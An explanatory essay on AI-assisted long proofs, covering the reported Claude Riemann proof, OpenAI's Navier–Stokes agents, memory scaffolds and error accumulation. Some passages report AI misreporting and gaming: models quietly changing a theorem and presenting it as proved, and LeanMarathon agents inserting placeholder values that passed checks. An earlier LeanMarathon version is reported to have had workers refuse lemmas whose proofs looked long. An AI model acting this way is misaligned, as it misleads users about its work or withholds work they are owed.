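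Whole numbers have no derivative, so this argument doesn't carry over directly, and a similar proof needs some replacement for multiplicity. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, where one of them had already given a very simple proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis. In terms of the branching example, he supplied the first few decisions, and that simple proof was an early sign in their favour.

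A chain of theta lifts replaced multiplicity. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another, and each lift in the chain mimics multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a weighted count of the primes up to X, so the chain has a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge thought the line suggesting this length would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", although he added that the length could hardly have been anything else.

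News reports disagree about who thought of the chain. Freedom Bunker credits Claude, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge and credits Claude only with the chain's length. In the note, Alpöge credits neither of them with the chain, writing that the ideas in the toy setting "led us to examine" it. The length is the only step in the quoted passage that he credits to Claude alone, but he says there were tens of such moments.

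His account is also good evidence of what he told Claude to do, but weaker evidence of what Claude did afterwards. He admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes him as presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

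The reports also disagree about how long the proof took. Techno-Science says six weeks, as does Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, which cites the BBC. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes months of work, and so does Quanta Magazine, according to Torres's summary. The note fairly clearly supports about six weeks, counted from the first idea on its timeline. That timeline, which Alpöge says Claude compiled, covers 41 days. The note also contains the phrase "in recent months", but there Alpöge is describing his work with Claude in general, which he contrasts with "this time".

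That figure leaves out a lot of preparation. Alpöge wrote that he had been planning for this problem since his student days and had learned the tools he thought he might need. A person was also choosing directions along the way, so the six weeks are not a time horizon in the sense used by the research organization METR, which measures the length of tasks a model completes by itself.

After the announcement, other people began to extract the plan from the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the core argument in 15 steps, according to the Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* on Root.cz. One of the central ideas is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a simple version with whole numbers, a number that 2 divides m times over is either zero or at least 2 to the power m. Fifteen steps is very few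 for 17 million lines of Lean, but Rubinstein's account, like most papers, leaves out the failed attempts.

Extending a proof method seems to be much faster than finding one. On November 29, nine days after the announcement, the company Axiom Math said it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Its Lean version assumes three outside results without proof, and according to Root.cz, nobody has independently confirmed the extension in full.

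### Did the proof need a human plan?

Steven Strogatz of Cornell thought Alpöge clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared him to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* concludes that Claude wasn't working autonomously and that Alpöge's years of preparation let him guide it.

He also decided to attempt the proof in the first place. thezvi reproduces an exchange in which Claude put the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. An agent that chose its projects by that estimate would not have started this one. Claude was too pessimistic, but so were most people, who would not have started it either. Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and expert forecasters gave only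 a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI.

There is also strong evidence against planning being a limit. Most of OpenAI's October results (377 of them, in Quanta's count) came from a single prompt. *AI #189*, by thezvi, reports that they included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average budget of three hours of computation per question. Nobody guided the system along the way in the single-prompt cases, so the system did whatever planning they required, though it may have tried many routes in those hours. A company that can give three hours of computation to every famous problem also doesn't have to predict which ones the system can solve.

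The work on the Navier–Stokes problem supports the same conclusion. Alpöge had been working on it for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. On September 1, after hearing rumours that Anthropic was close to solving one of the Millennium problems, OpenAI set a powerful model and millions of dollars of computing to work on a group of problems. A week later, it announced a solution to a forced version of Navier–Stokes, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Even a rumour that a problem is within reach is a valuable early sign, and in this case it came from people.

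Planning may still be an obstacle. If OpenAI tried all of the top 500 problems, its system failed to solve 410 of them. Some of those may need only more hours, and others an idea that the system would never come up with. OpenAI's October release also included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis but not of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved within six weeks. Expert steering over several weeks may add something that a few hours of unguided search don't, or Claude may simply have been the stronger model for this problem or had far more computing time. Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or his compute budget, so we can't separate these explanations.

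Alpöge's plan probably saved Claude a lot of searching, but it is unclear whether Claude could have managed without it. His guidance contained mathematical ideas, unlike the contentless prompting that Litt thought a program could take over. But those ideas came from a toy setting that Claude could also have explored, and a system that tried many toy settings in parallel might have found the same one.

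Someone at Anthropic could test this fairly directly by giving the same version of Claude only the statement of the hypothesis, letting it run without a mathematician, and measuring how much more computation it needs, if it finds a proof at all. The model must have no internet access, and it must be the old version, because later models will probably have the proof in their training text and so won't need a plan.

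## Working on a proof longer than the model can read at once

In a long project, the lemmas, calculations and failed attempts soon add up to more text than fits in the model's context window, which limits how much it can read at once. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, has a window of 400,000 tokens, according to Willison, and some other models accept about a million. A separate cap limits how much a model can write in one response, which for GPT-5.2 is 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 words. Models also tend to use the text in their window less reliably as it fills up, so they can have trouble with a proof much shorter than the window.

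The Riemann proof is far beyond all of these limits. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news report, gives its size as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. If a line averages 10 tokens, that is about 174 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 174 times. Writing it out would take more than 1,350 responses of 128,000 tokens each. The 10-token average is a guess, but the prose version gives a similar figure. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge had a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, or 125 to 250 million tokens at 500 to 1,000 tokens a page.

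A model working on one part of this proof can fit at most about 0.6% of it in its context window. Even a table of contents wouldn't fit, because one 10-token line per file would total 1.75 million tokens. Lean makes this less of a problem, since an agent can use a proved lemma after reading only its statement. But the system still has to choose which statements to put in the window for each call.

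### More text can make the answer worse

Developers often test long context windows by hiding a fact in a long text and asking the model for it. Proving a lemma is harder because the model may need to combine a definition from page 3, an assumption from page 40, and the reason an earlier attempt failed, without being told that these are the three things that matter.

*RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to real proof work. Its scaffold, RMA (Research Math Agents), develops a prose proof over several rounds. In each round it looks for gaps in the proof, ranks them by severity, tries to repair the worst ones and grades the result. Between rounds it keeps separate records, including old versions of the proof, open gaps, past attempts, definitions and notes on the literature.

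Before each call to the model, a part of the scaffold called the orchestrator selects the records that the task needs. For example, to repair a gap, the model gets the current proof, a description of the gap, the claims the gap depends on and earlier attempts to repair it. If this is too much text, the orchestrator removes whole records, starting with the least important, so the model never gets only part of a lemma.

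Zhao and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. They ran each version on 30 research problems, with at most $100 to spend on each problem, and had a language model score the proofs:

| Version of the system | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Full RMA | 8.5 |
| Stored text cut off at the size limit, without selection | 5.7 |
| Everything in the store goes into every call | 3.4 |
| Only the previous round is remembered | 4.8 |
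| Nothing is remembered between rounds | 2.6 |
| A simple loop of criticism and revision in place of RMA | 4.5 |

Giving the model all the text worked worse than cutting it off at an arbitrary point, even though that discards information. Distraction is probably part of the reason, but not necessarily all of it. Zhao and colleagues point out that longer requests also use more resources and change how the model completes its answers.

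Some researchers argue that agents fail at long proofs more often because they lose track of their state than because the model can't find a valid next step. That state consists of what is still open, what depends on it and what the agent has already tried. The typical result is a proof that looks finished but relies on an unproved lemma.

The table supports this only in part. RMA without any memory scored 2.6, worse than the simple loop, which has none of RMA's structure, so some of the drop must come from breaking a system built around its memory. Turning off the structured literature search also reduced the score to 4.2, lower than the version that remembered only the previous round. Keeping track of the state clearly matters a lot, but the experiment doesn't show that losing track of it causes most failures.

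### Summaries and stored records

The simplest way to deal with a full context window is to have the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. A scaffold can repeat this as often as necessary, but each summary leaves something out, and in mathematics small conditions matter. Suppose an agent proves a bound for all n above 100 and the summary records only that "the bound holds". Ten calls later, the agent may apply the bound to n = 7 because the condition is no longer in its window.

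Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing RMA's separate records with summaries while keeping the model, the budget and the rest of the system the same. Mathematicians who didn't know which version had written which proof passed 25 of 30 proofs from full RMA and 16 of 30 from the version with summaries. The verdicts differed on 17 problems, and full RMA did better on 13 of them. This is not very strong evidence (p = 0.049). If one of those 13 had gone the other way, the p-value would have been about 0.14.

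An external store keeps the exact wording, so the condition on n isn't lost. The hard part is then finding the right record at the right time, because the model can't use a record that the orchestrator doesn't select. RMA mostly follows links between a gap and the claims, attempts and notes connected to it. This is reasonable, but an old attempt at an unrelated lemma, with no link to the gap, may contain exactly the trick that the model needs.

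RMA's results on other problems suggest that the extra organization helps. In the second batch of First Proof, a set of ten research problems with expert graders, RMA solved eight for $1,850, while the simple loop solved four on the same budget. Spending $3,571 on RMA didn't increase the number solved. The organizers of another test, with 40 unpublished problems, found that RMA solved 42.5% of them, while the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 12.5% by itself. However, they didn't equalize computation, so the gap can't all be attributed to better memory.

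### Splitting the proof into a graph of lemmas

With a store, one agent still tries to improve the whole proof. Another approach is to divide the proof so that no agent needs to see all of it. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for autoformalization, where the system has to produce a complete Lean version of a research paper written in prose.

They call agent durability the "central bottleneck" in this work. By durability they mean whether a system can stay coherent for many hours, keep aiming at the right theorem and prevent one bad decision from ruining everything that follows. They describe three ways in which a single long-running agent fails:

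- **Coherence loss.** As in a Sudoku, every step has to fit with all the others, and the agent repairs one part of the proof by damaging another.
- **Self-evaluation bias.** The agent is too confident when it judges its own output.
- **Irreversibility.** Once the work has drifted away from the target, the agent can't bring it back, and later steps build on the mistake.

LeanMarathon starts with an agent that reads the paper and writes a skeleton, a single Lean file containing the definitions and the statement of every lemma, with placeholders where the proofs will go. A second agent compares the main theorems in the skeleton with a separate list of what they are supposed to state. The lemmas form a graph in which each lemma points to the ones its proof uses. A program finds the lemmas whose dependencies are all proved and gives each to its own worker agent.

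A worker can change only the proof of its own lemma and a small area just before it. If it finds that the lemma is false or badly stated, it files a report, and a repair agent fixes the skeleton. Lean and a set of automatic checks, rather than the agent itself, determine whether an agent's work is good enough. One of these checks rejects any lemma that no later result uses, since unused lemmas are a typical sign that an agent has strayed from the main proof.

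The agents share information only through the Lean file and the reports, so when one agent's context window fills up and the software compresses its contents, the other agents lose nothing. Workers contributed 135 pieces over three runs, up to 16 in a single round, without a conflict.

Zhang and colleagues tested LeanMarathon on two 2026 papers that cover four Erdős problems. Problem 1051 is about whether a certain fast-converging series has an irrational sum. Problems 164 and 1196 are about primitive sets, in which no number divides another, and problem 1217 is about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next. LeanMarathon formalized all seven target theorems, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in total. It used GPT-5.5, apparently with a context window of 258,000 tokens.

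| Run | Lean lines | Finished file in tokens, at 10 per line | Tokens processed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem 1051 and its generalizations | 8,513 | 85,000 | 308 million | $257 |
| Problem 1196 | 3,988 | 40,000 | 245 million | $189 |
| Problems 164 and 1217 | 14,592 | 146,000 | 796 million | $624 |

By this estimate, all three finished files would fit in the model's context window, but the text it processed while producing them would far exceed it. Most of that processing was rereading. New input cost ten times as much as cached input (text the model has recently processed and receives again), and output cost sixty times as much. With total costs this low, more than 90% of the tokens in each run must have been cached input.

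One disadvantage of dividing a proof is that a worker can't tell whether it has been divided badly. On problem 1217, for example, the agents reopened one lemma in ten rounds. For a long time the repair agent kept moving more of the argument into a single package that later lemmas could use. In round 25 it split up the package to follow the order of the paper, which invalidated four finished proofs.

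Seeing only part of a proof at a time can also be useful. The published proof for the generalized version of problem 1051 contains a gap, because one step uses a lower bound at a point where the paper hasn't established it. A worker noticed the gap, and the repair agent fixed the argument by weakening an earlier lemma.

An earlier version of LeanMarathon worked on the same paper for about twelve days, restarted its skeleton about eight times, and ended with 12,910 lines, 26 missing proofs and none of the four target theorems. Its repair agent had no access to the original paper, so it couldn't check whether the skeleton had drifted from it, and it added machinery that the paper never used. Its workers could also refuse a lemma because the proof looked too long, and they often did. Zhang and colleagues changed both and conclude that both changes were necessary. That may be right, but they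 made the changes together, so the comparison doesn't show whether each was needed.

If access to the paper was the more important change, that is a problem for research, because a system looking for a new proof has no finished argument to compare its work with. Splitting a proof into pieces also doesn't help much if the system can't do one of them. LeanMarathon also failed on OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which relies on number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The agents represented a number field, a central object in the argument, by a dummy record and filled in placeholder values at the key step. The file passed the automatic checks, but the run got stuck on later geometric steps that needed real objects.

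### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI used parallel work on a far larger scale for its Navier–Stokes result. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort that began on September 1 put several groups of agents on each of the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that a fluid's motion stays smooth in a particular setting, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI assigned A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

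OpenAI also tried some easier problems. One was whether the motion can break down in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved a version with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched to a further trained version of the model during the work.

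The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It proved version C, and with it version D, on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages for this problem, an average of 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of the 10,000 agents. These averages are rough, since OpenAI added agents along the way and other groups also worked on the problem. The average agent wrote enough to fill a million-token window 13 times. It sent a message only about once every 48,000 tokens, so agents didn't share most of their thinking. No agent could have read all the messages, which would total 270 million tokens even at 100 tokens each.

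OpenAI disclosed only part of how the agents shared their findings. Agents could send messages to others in their group. OpenAI later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the groups, including the one that succeeded. OpenAI did not explain how the system stored messages, which messages each agent read, or how Codex decided what was useful.

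That selection may have mattered a lot. Collecting insights across groups is a form of summarizing, so it can drop a condition or a half-finished idea, just as a single agent's summary can. It can also push groups towards the same approach, which defeats some of the purpose of separating them. But without any sharing, thousands of agents would have kept rediscovering the same lemmas and repeating the same failed approaches. We can't tell how much of the 130 billion tokens was repeated work.

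OpenAI's account doesn't give a cost in dollars. The figure of "millions of dollars" comes from a call between company executives and journalists, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated $6–10 million for Navier–Stokes and $15–20 million for all the problems together, based on OpenAI's public prices. Willison reached a similar total of $15 million by pricing all 300 billion output tokens at the rate for GPT-6 Astra. A different, unreleased model found the proof, so OpenAI's actual costs may have been quite different. Willison's figure also leaves out everything the agents read, and the LeanMarathon runs show how much rereading such work can involve.

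The Euler result took 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents working for 50 hours), compared with as many as 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI's Noam Brown called the Navier–Stokes work a "very expensive process" but said that costs tend to fall as companies become more efficient.

### What a small view still costs

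AI systems can now produce proofs much longer than their context window, but the window may make those proofs longer than they need to be. The Riemann proof was reportedly compressed to 76,000 lines. At 10 tokens per line, that is about 760,000 tokens, so the argument might fit in a single million-token window.

Some of the padding may come from repeated proofs, because an agent that can't see an existing lemma will prove it again. Zhao and colleagues list repeated derivations among the effects of an agent losing its state. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Riemann proof, and Claude may simply write very long Lean code. How Claude's sessions passed their results to each other is also unknown.

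Seeing only part of a proof probably does the most harm when the whole proof needs reorganizing. A mathematician who realizes halfway through that a different definition would make everything simpler can go back and change it. In LeanMarathon, such a change invalidated four proofs in a development that ended at 14,592 lines. In a development of 17 million lines, it might invalidate thousands, and an agent that sees less than 1% of the proof would have trouble noticing that the change was worth making.

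## Keeping a long argument free of contradictions and errors

A system that splits a long proof among many agents still has to get every piece right and make the pieces fit together. One false lemma can invalidate everything that depends on it, so the risk grows with the length of the proof.

### How errors add up

Suppose a proof has n steps and each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The whole proof is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With 1,000 steps and e = 0.001, this is about 37%. To raise it to 90%, the system has to reduce e to about 0.0001.

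A checker can do the same job as a more accurate prover. If it catches a share d of the errors, and the system repairs everything it catches, the error rate per step falls to e(1 − d). This is how the chance of a sound proof changes when e = 0.001:

| Steps | No checker | Checker catches 90% | Checker catches 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |

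Real errors are not independent, though. A model that misreads a definition will probably go wrong everywhere it uses that definition. If errors came in clusters of ten, with the same average of one per 1,000 steps, a 1,000-step proof would contain a tenth of a cluster on average and be sound about 90% of the time. Clustering therefore makes a sound proof more likely, but correlated errors can make checking much less effective. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors.

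The model also treats every error as fatal. If half of the errors are harmless, such as a wrong constant that nothing later depends on, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a fatal error rises from 37% to 61%. Mathematicians also repair most of their serious errors, because a theorem is often true even when its first proof has a gap. LeanMarathon's agents likewise fixed the published argument for Erdős problem 1051.

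### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The same model works with time in place of steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

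Ord found that this fitted METR's data on software tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. It also implies that an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length will succeed 80% of the time only on tasks a third as long, and 99% only on tasks about one-seventieth as long.

People did better on long tasks than a half-life would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

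In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower k means failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on about 6% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 0.1% under a constant rate. But its 99% horizon shrinks from 1/70 of the 50% horizon to roughly 1/1,200.

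However, a falling curve like this doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Overall success then falls to 50% at 2.6 hours but doesn't reach 25% until ten hours. The failure rate seems to decline, even though it is constant within each task, because almost all the long tasks that agents complete are the easier ones.

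Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve like METR's can't show whether the failure rate changes during a task, however good the data, and used repeated runs of the same task instead. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the single task with the same success rate is longer than two hours, and if the rate rises, it is shorter.

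None of the models showed clear evidence of a declining rate. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer release, nine of the ten most capable models showed a rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues, which the data can't confirm. If tasks get harder faster than they get longer, the rate would also appear to rise. This is a single-author preprint for which AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so I wouldn't put much weight on the rising rate. The claim that a decline hasn't been proven is stronger, because the example with two kinds of task is enough to support it.

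### Errors that breed errors

A more direct approach is to score every step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a two-digit number, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without a chain of thought, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

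The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues changed the record of the models' earlier answers. Even when the record was fully correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. The largest models mostly avoided this decline. But the more wrong answers the researchers added to the record, the more mistakes the models made next, and larger models were no less affected. A likely reason is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the same way, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them.

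Reasoning seemed to fix the problem, since earlier mistakes no longer affected Qwen3 models when they wrote a chain of thought before answering. A separate test had models add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet came next with 432. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one per 10,000 steps. A 1,000-step proof would need that error rate to have a 90% chance of being correct, but adding two numbers is much easier than proving a lemma.

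The fix may also not work for proofs. The Qwen3 models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their chains of thought, so they may have avoided old mistakes by not using those answers. A model writing a long proof has to use its earlier results, such as lemma 3 when it proves lemma 40.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested reasoning models in a situation closer to this. They showed each model a wrong solution to a problem, told it to check the solution, and then had it write its own. On contest problems of medium difficulty, accuracy changed as follows:

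| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, one wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy when given a wrong draft, and on some other problem sets they lost none. Smaller open models lost a lot, and labelling the draft as wrong didn't prevent this. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could measure how similar two solutions were, the new solutions still resembled the wrong draft. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from round to round as it revised its own answers, but improved with a majority vote among independent answers.

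Doing well on a problem when the context has no errors only partly protects a model from the effects of earlier mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved spatial puzzles with and without such mistakes in the conversation. The correlation between the two success rates was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, but 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The error rate per step also depends heavily on the kind of step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row without a chain of thought. For each record, it had to update a counter, add two numbers and notice whether the record had appeared before. It never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps, but the risk of a first error in recognizing old records rose from about 0.2% per step to 1.1% after step 200. When Serval changed the counter to a wrong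 value, the model kept counting from that value in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the correct value before each message, it recovered within two steps. Similarly, an agent writing a proof might do the algebra on page 60 reliably but forget what it assumed on page 3. This is another reason to store exact statements outside the model and show them to it again when it needs them.

Tests on late-2026 models show that long tasks are still hard. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, built 105 computer-administration tasks, each divided into segments that depend on what the previous ones changed. None of the six models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed even half of the tasks. A model that completes each segment 89% of the time would pass a six-segment task only about half the time. Each run stopped at the first failed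 segment, so the tests don't show whether these models are misled by their own mistakes.

### A million steps without an error

If old mistakes cause new ones, a system can hide the model's earlier steps from it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gave every move to a separate agent that received only what it needed for that move. Several agents voted on each move until one answer led by a fixed number of votes. MAKER also threw out badly formatted answers, because a formatting mistake often means the reasoning is wrong too.

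Voting works very well if errors are independent. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and all the wrong votes agree. If a move must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of making every move correctly is about 34%. With a lead of four, it is about 99%.

But Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance how to divide the puzzle into steps, and the system could check whether two answers were the same just by comparing them. Neither is true of a new proof. Voting also doesn't help when most agents make the same mistake, and in mathematics all of them can accept a plausible but false argument.

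### When each step looks right

Some errors in a proof aren't in any one step. They come from the way two distant steps fit together. Suppose a long paper starts with this correct lemma: if a prime number p divides the product ab, then p divides a or b. Later sections could misuse it in at least four ways:

| Failure | What happens later | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A symbol changes meaning | Section 4 uses p for any whole number above 1 and applies the lemma | 4 divides 2 × 6 but neither 2 nor 6 |
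| A hypothesis disappears | A summary leaves out the word "prime", and section 5 applies the lemma to 6 | 6 divides 4 × 9 but neither 4 nor 9 |
| The lemma becomes stronger | Section 6 uses it to conclude that p divides exactly one of a and b | 3 divides 3 × 6 and also divides both factors |
| The argument is circular | The proof of the lemma cites unique factorization into primes, which the appendix proves with the lemma | Both statements are true, but the paper proves neither |

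Someone who reads section 4 by itself would find nothing wrong with it. The simple error model doesn't account for these errors because it is based on the number of steps, and they depend on pairs of steps. A proof with 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs, and doubling its length roughly quadruples that number. The steps in most pairs are unrelated, so the risk grows more slowly than the number of pairs, but it may well grow faster than the length of the proof.

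Models also change the problem. While developing QED, An and colleagues saw models alter a quantifier, add an assumption or prove a special case, and then present the result as a proof of the original theorem. Such a proof can be consistent and still not prove what the user asked for.

### Stellar Colosseum

Google researchers designed Stellar Colosseum, a scaffold for long proofs in prose, partly to deal with these failures. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof can be too long for a model to write in one response, so the model leaves out details or doesn't finish. If a later section uses a step that nobody proved, the error spreads. For example, section 2 might include the claim that a bound "follows easily", section 5 cites the bound, and section 8 cites section 5. A reviewer of section 8 then has no reason to look at section 2.

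Colosseum explores different strategies and doesn't start on the proof until one is concrete enough, which means that every open claim is stated precisely and none is likely to change the overall structure. An agent then divides the proof into sections and records which other sections each one may use. Other agents write the sections, in parallel where possible, and a reviewer checks each section against its assignment and the sections it relies on.

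At each difficult stage, the system generates 16 or more candidates. Reviewers look for counterexamples, circular arguments, hypotheses that have become stronger without being flagged, misused theorems and missing results that later sections need. Other agents then combine small, overlapping groups of candidates, level by level, until one is left. The criticisms stay attached to the candidates throughout, so objections aren't lost when candidates merge.

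Finally, several reviewers read the whole assembled proof, looking for problems such as a symbol whose meaning changes between sections. One specific fatal error is enough to reject the proof, so the reviewers don't vote. The system then repairs the affected sections or, if the strategy itself has failed, goes back to exploring.

Lin and colleagues tested Colosseum on TCS-Bench, which has 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science:

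| Model | Solved alone | Solved in Colosseum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 55.0% |
| Both Gemini models, submitting one of their two proofs | – | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro | 68.0% | – |

The rise from 30.3% to 54.0% with the same model is large, but Colosseum uses far more computation, and the test doesn't show which part of the design helped. The three-point lead over GPT-5.6 Pro is much less meaningful, because the proofs were scored by an automated grader with a reported accuracy of only a little over 90%. That accuracy was measured on the same 100 expert-labelled proofs that the team had used to tune the grader's prompt.

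Colosseum also contributed to five new research results and wrote proof drafts of 46 and 75 pages for two constructions that answer a question Donald Knuth asked about cycles in a network. So it can sustain a long argument. But a 75-page draft has many places where errors like those in the lemma example could occur. The reviewers didn't find any, though Lin and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove there are none.

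### Why the prover shouldn't check its own proof

A model that works on a proof for hours often assumes along the way that the theorem is true, for instance to work out what a lemma would need to state. If the same session then checks the proof, that earlier work is still in the context window, and the model can mistake something it assumed for something it proved. An and colleagues found that this led to circular reasoning, so they give QED's verifier only the problem and the finished proof. Every fact then has to be justified in the text.

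In QED's early versions, a fresh session of the same model still missed subtle errors, apparently because it reasoned in the same way as the prover. Colosseum's results fit this explanation. The score was 64.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier chose between the two Gemini proofs, and 71.0% when Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight critiques of the Gemini 3.1 Pro proof. The two methods differed in more than the model, so shared blind spots may explain only part of the gap.

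Separation also doesn't help a verifier that reads one section at a time, because a circular argument can span several sections that each look correct. A record of which sections use which makes circular arguments easy to find, as long as each section declares everything it uses. In the lemma example, a prover might cite unique factorization as a well-known theorem without declaring that the proof depends on it.

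### What changes when Lean checks every step

Lean rules out all four failures in the lemma example. A symbol keeps its definition, so the number 4 can't stand in for a prime. To apply a lemma, the author has to prove each hypothesis and gets exactly the conclusion the lemma states. A proof can't use a theorem that depends on that proof, so circular arguments fail.

When Lean checks each step, a model's errors waste time and money but don't make the finished proof unsound. Suppose a model gets each step right only half the time. Without a checker, its chance of writing 1,000 correct steps in a row is practically zero. If Lean rejects every wrong step immediately, the model needs two tries per step on average, or about 2,000 in total, assuming that every step is provable as stated and that the model doesn't keep making the same mistake.

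Without formal checking, the 17-million-line Riemann proof would hardly be credible. If Claude had made an average of one undetected error per million lines, the chance that the proof contained no errors would be about one in 24 million. For fully formal proofs, consistency between steps therefore no longer limits the length of a sound argument.

Lean can't check whether a formalization matches what the author meant, as LeanMarathon's dummy number field shows. It also can't check a strategy that nobody has stated precisely yet. A system still has to choose its strategy in prose, where dropping a hypothesis can lead it to try to prove a false lemma.

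## Checking whether a proof is right

There are three ways to check a proof written in prose. A human referee can read it, a grader (a language model that scores prose proofs) can read it, or someone can rewrite it in Lean.

Feng and colleagues note that peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, and that only a handful of people may be able to judge the solution to a given research problem. Referees also miss errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team rewrote 50 theorems from that journal in Lean and then had AI models audit the result. In seven of the papers, the theorem as printed was false because it left out an assumption. Most of these assumptions were trivial, and an expert would probably supply them without noticing.

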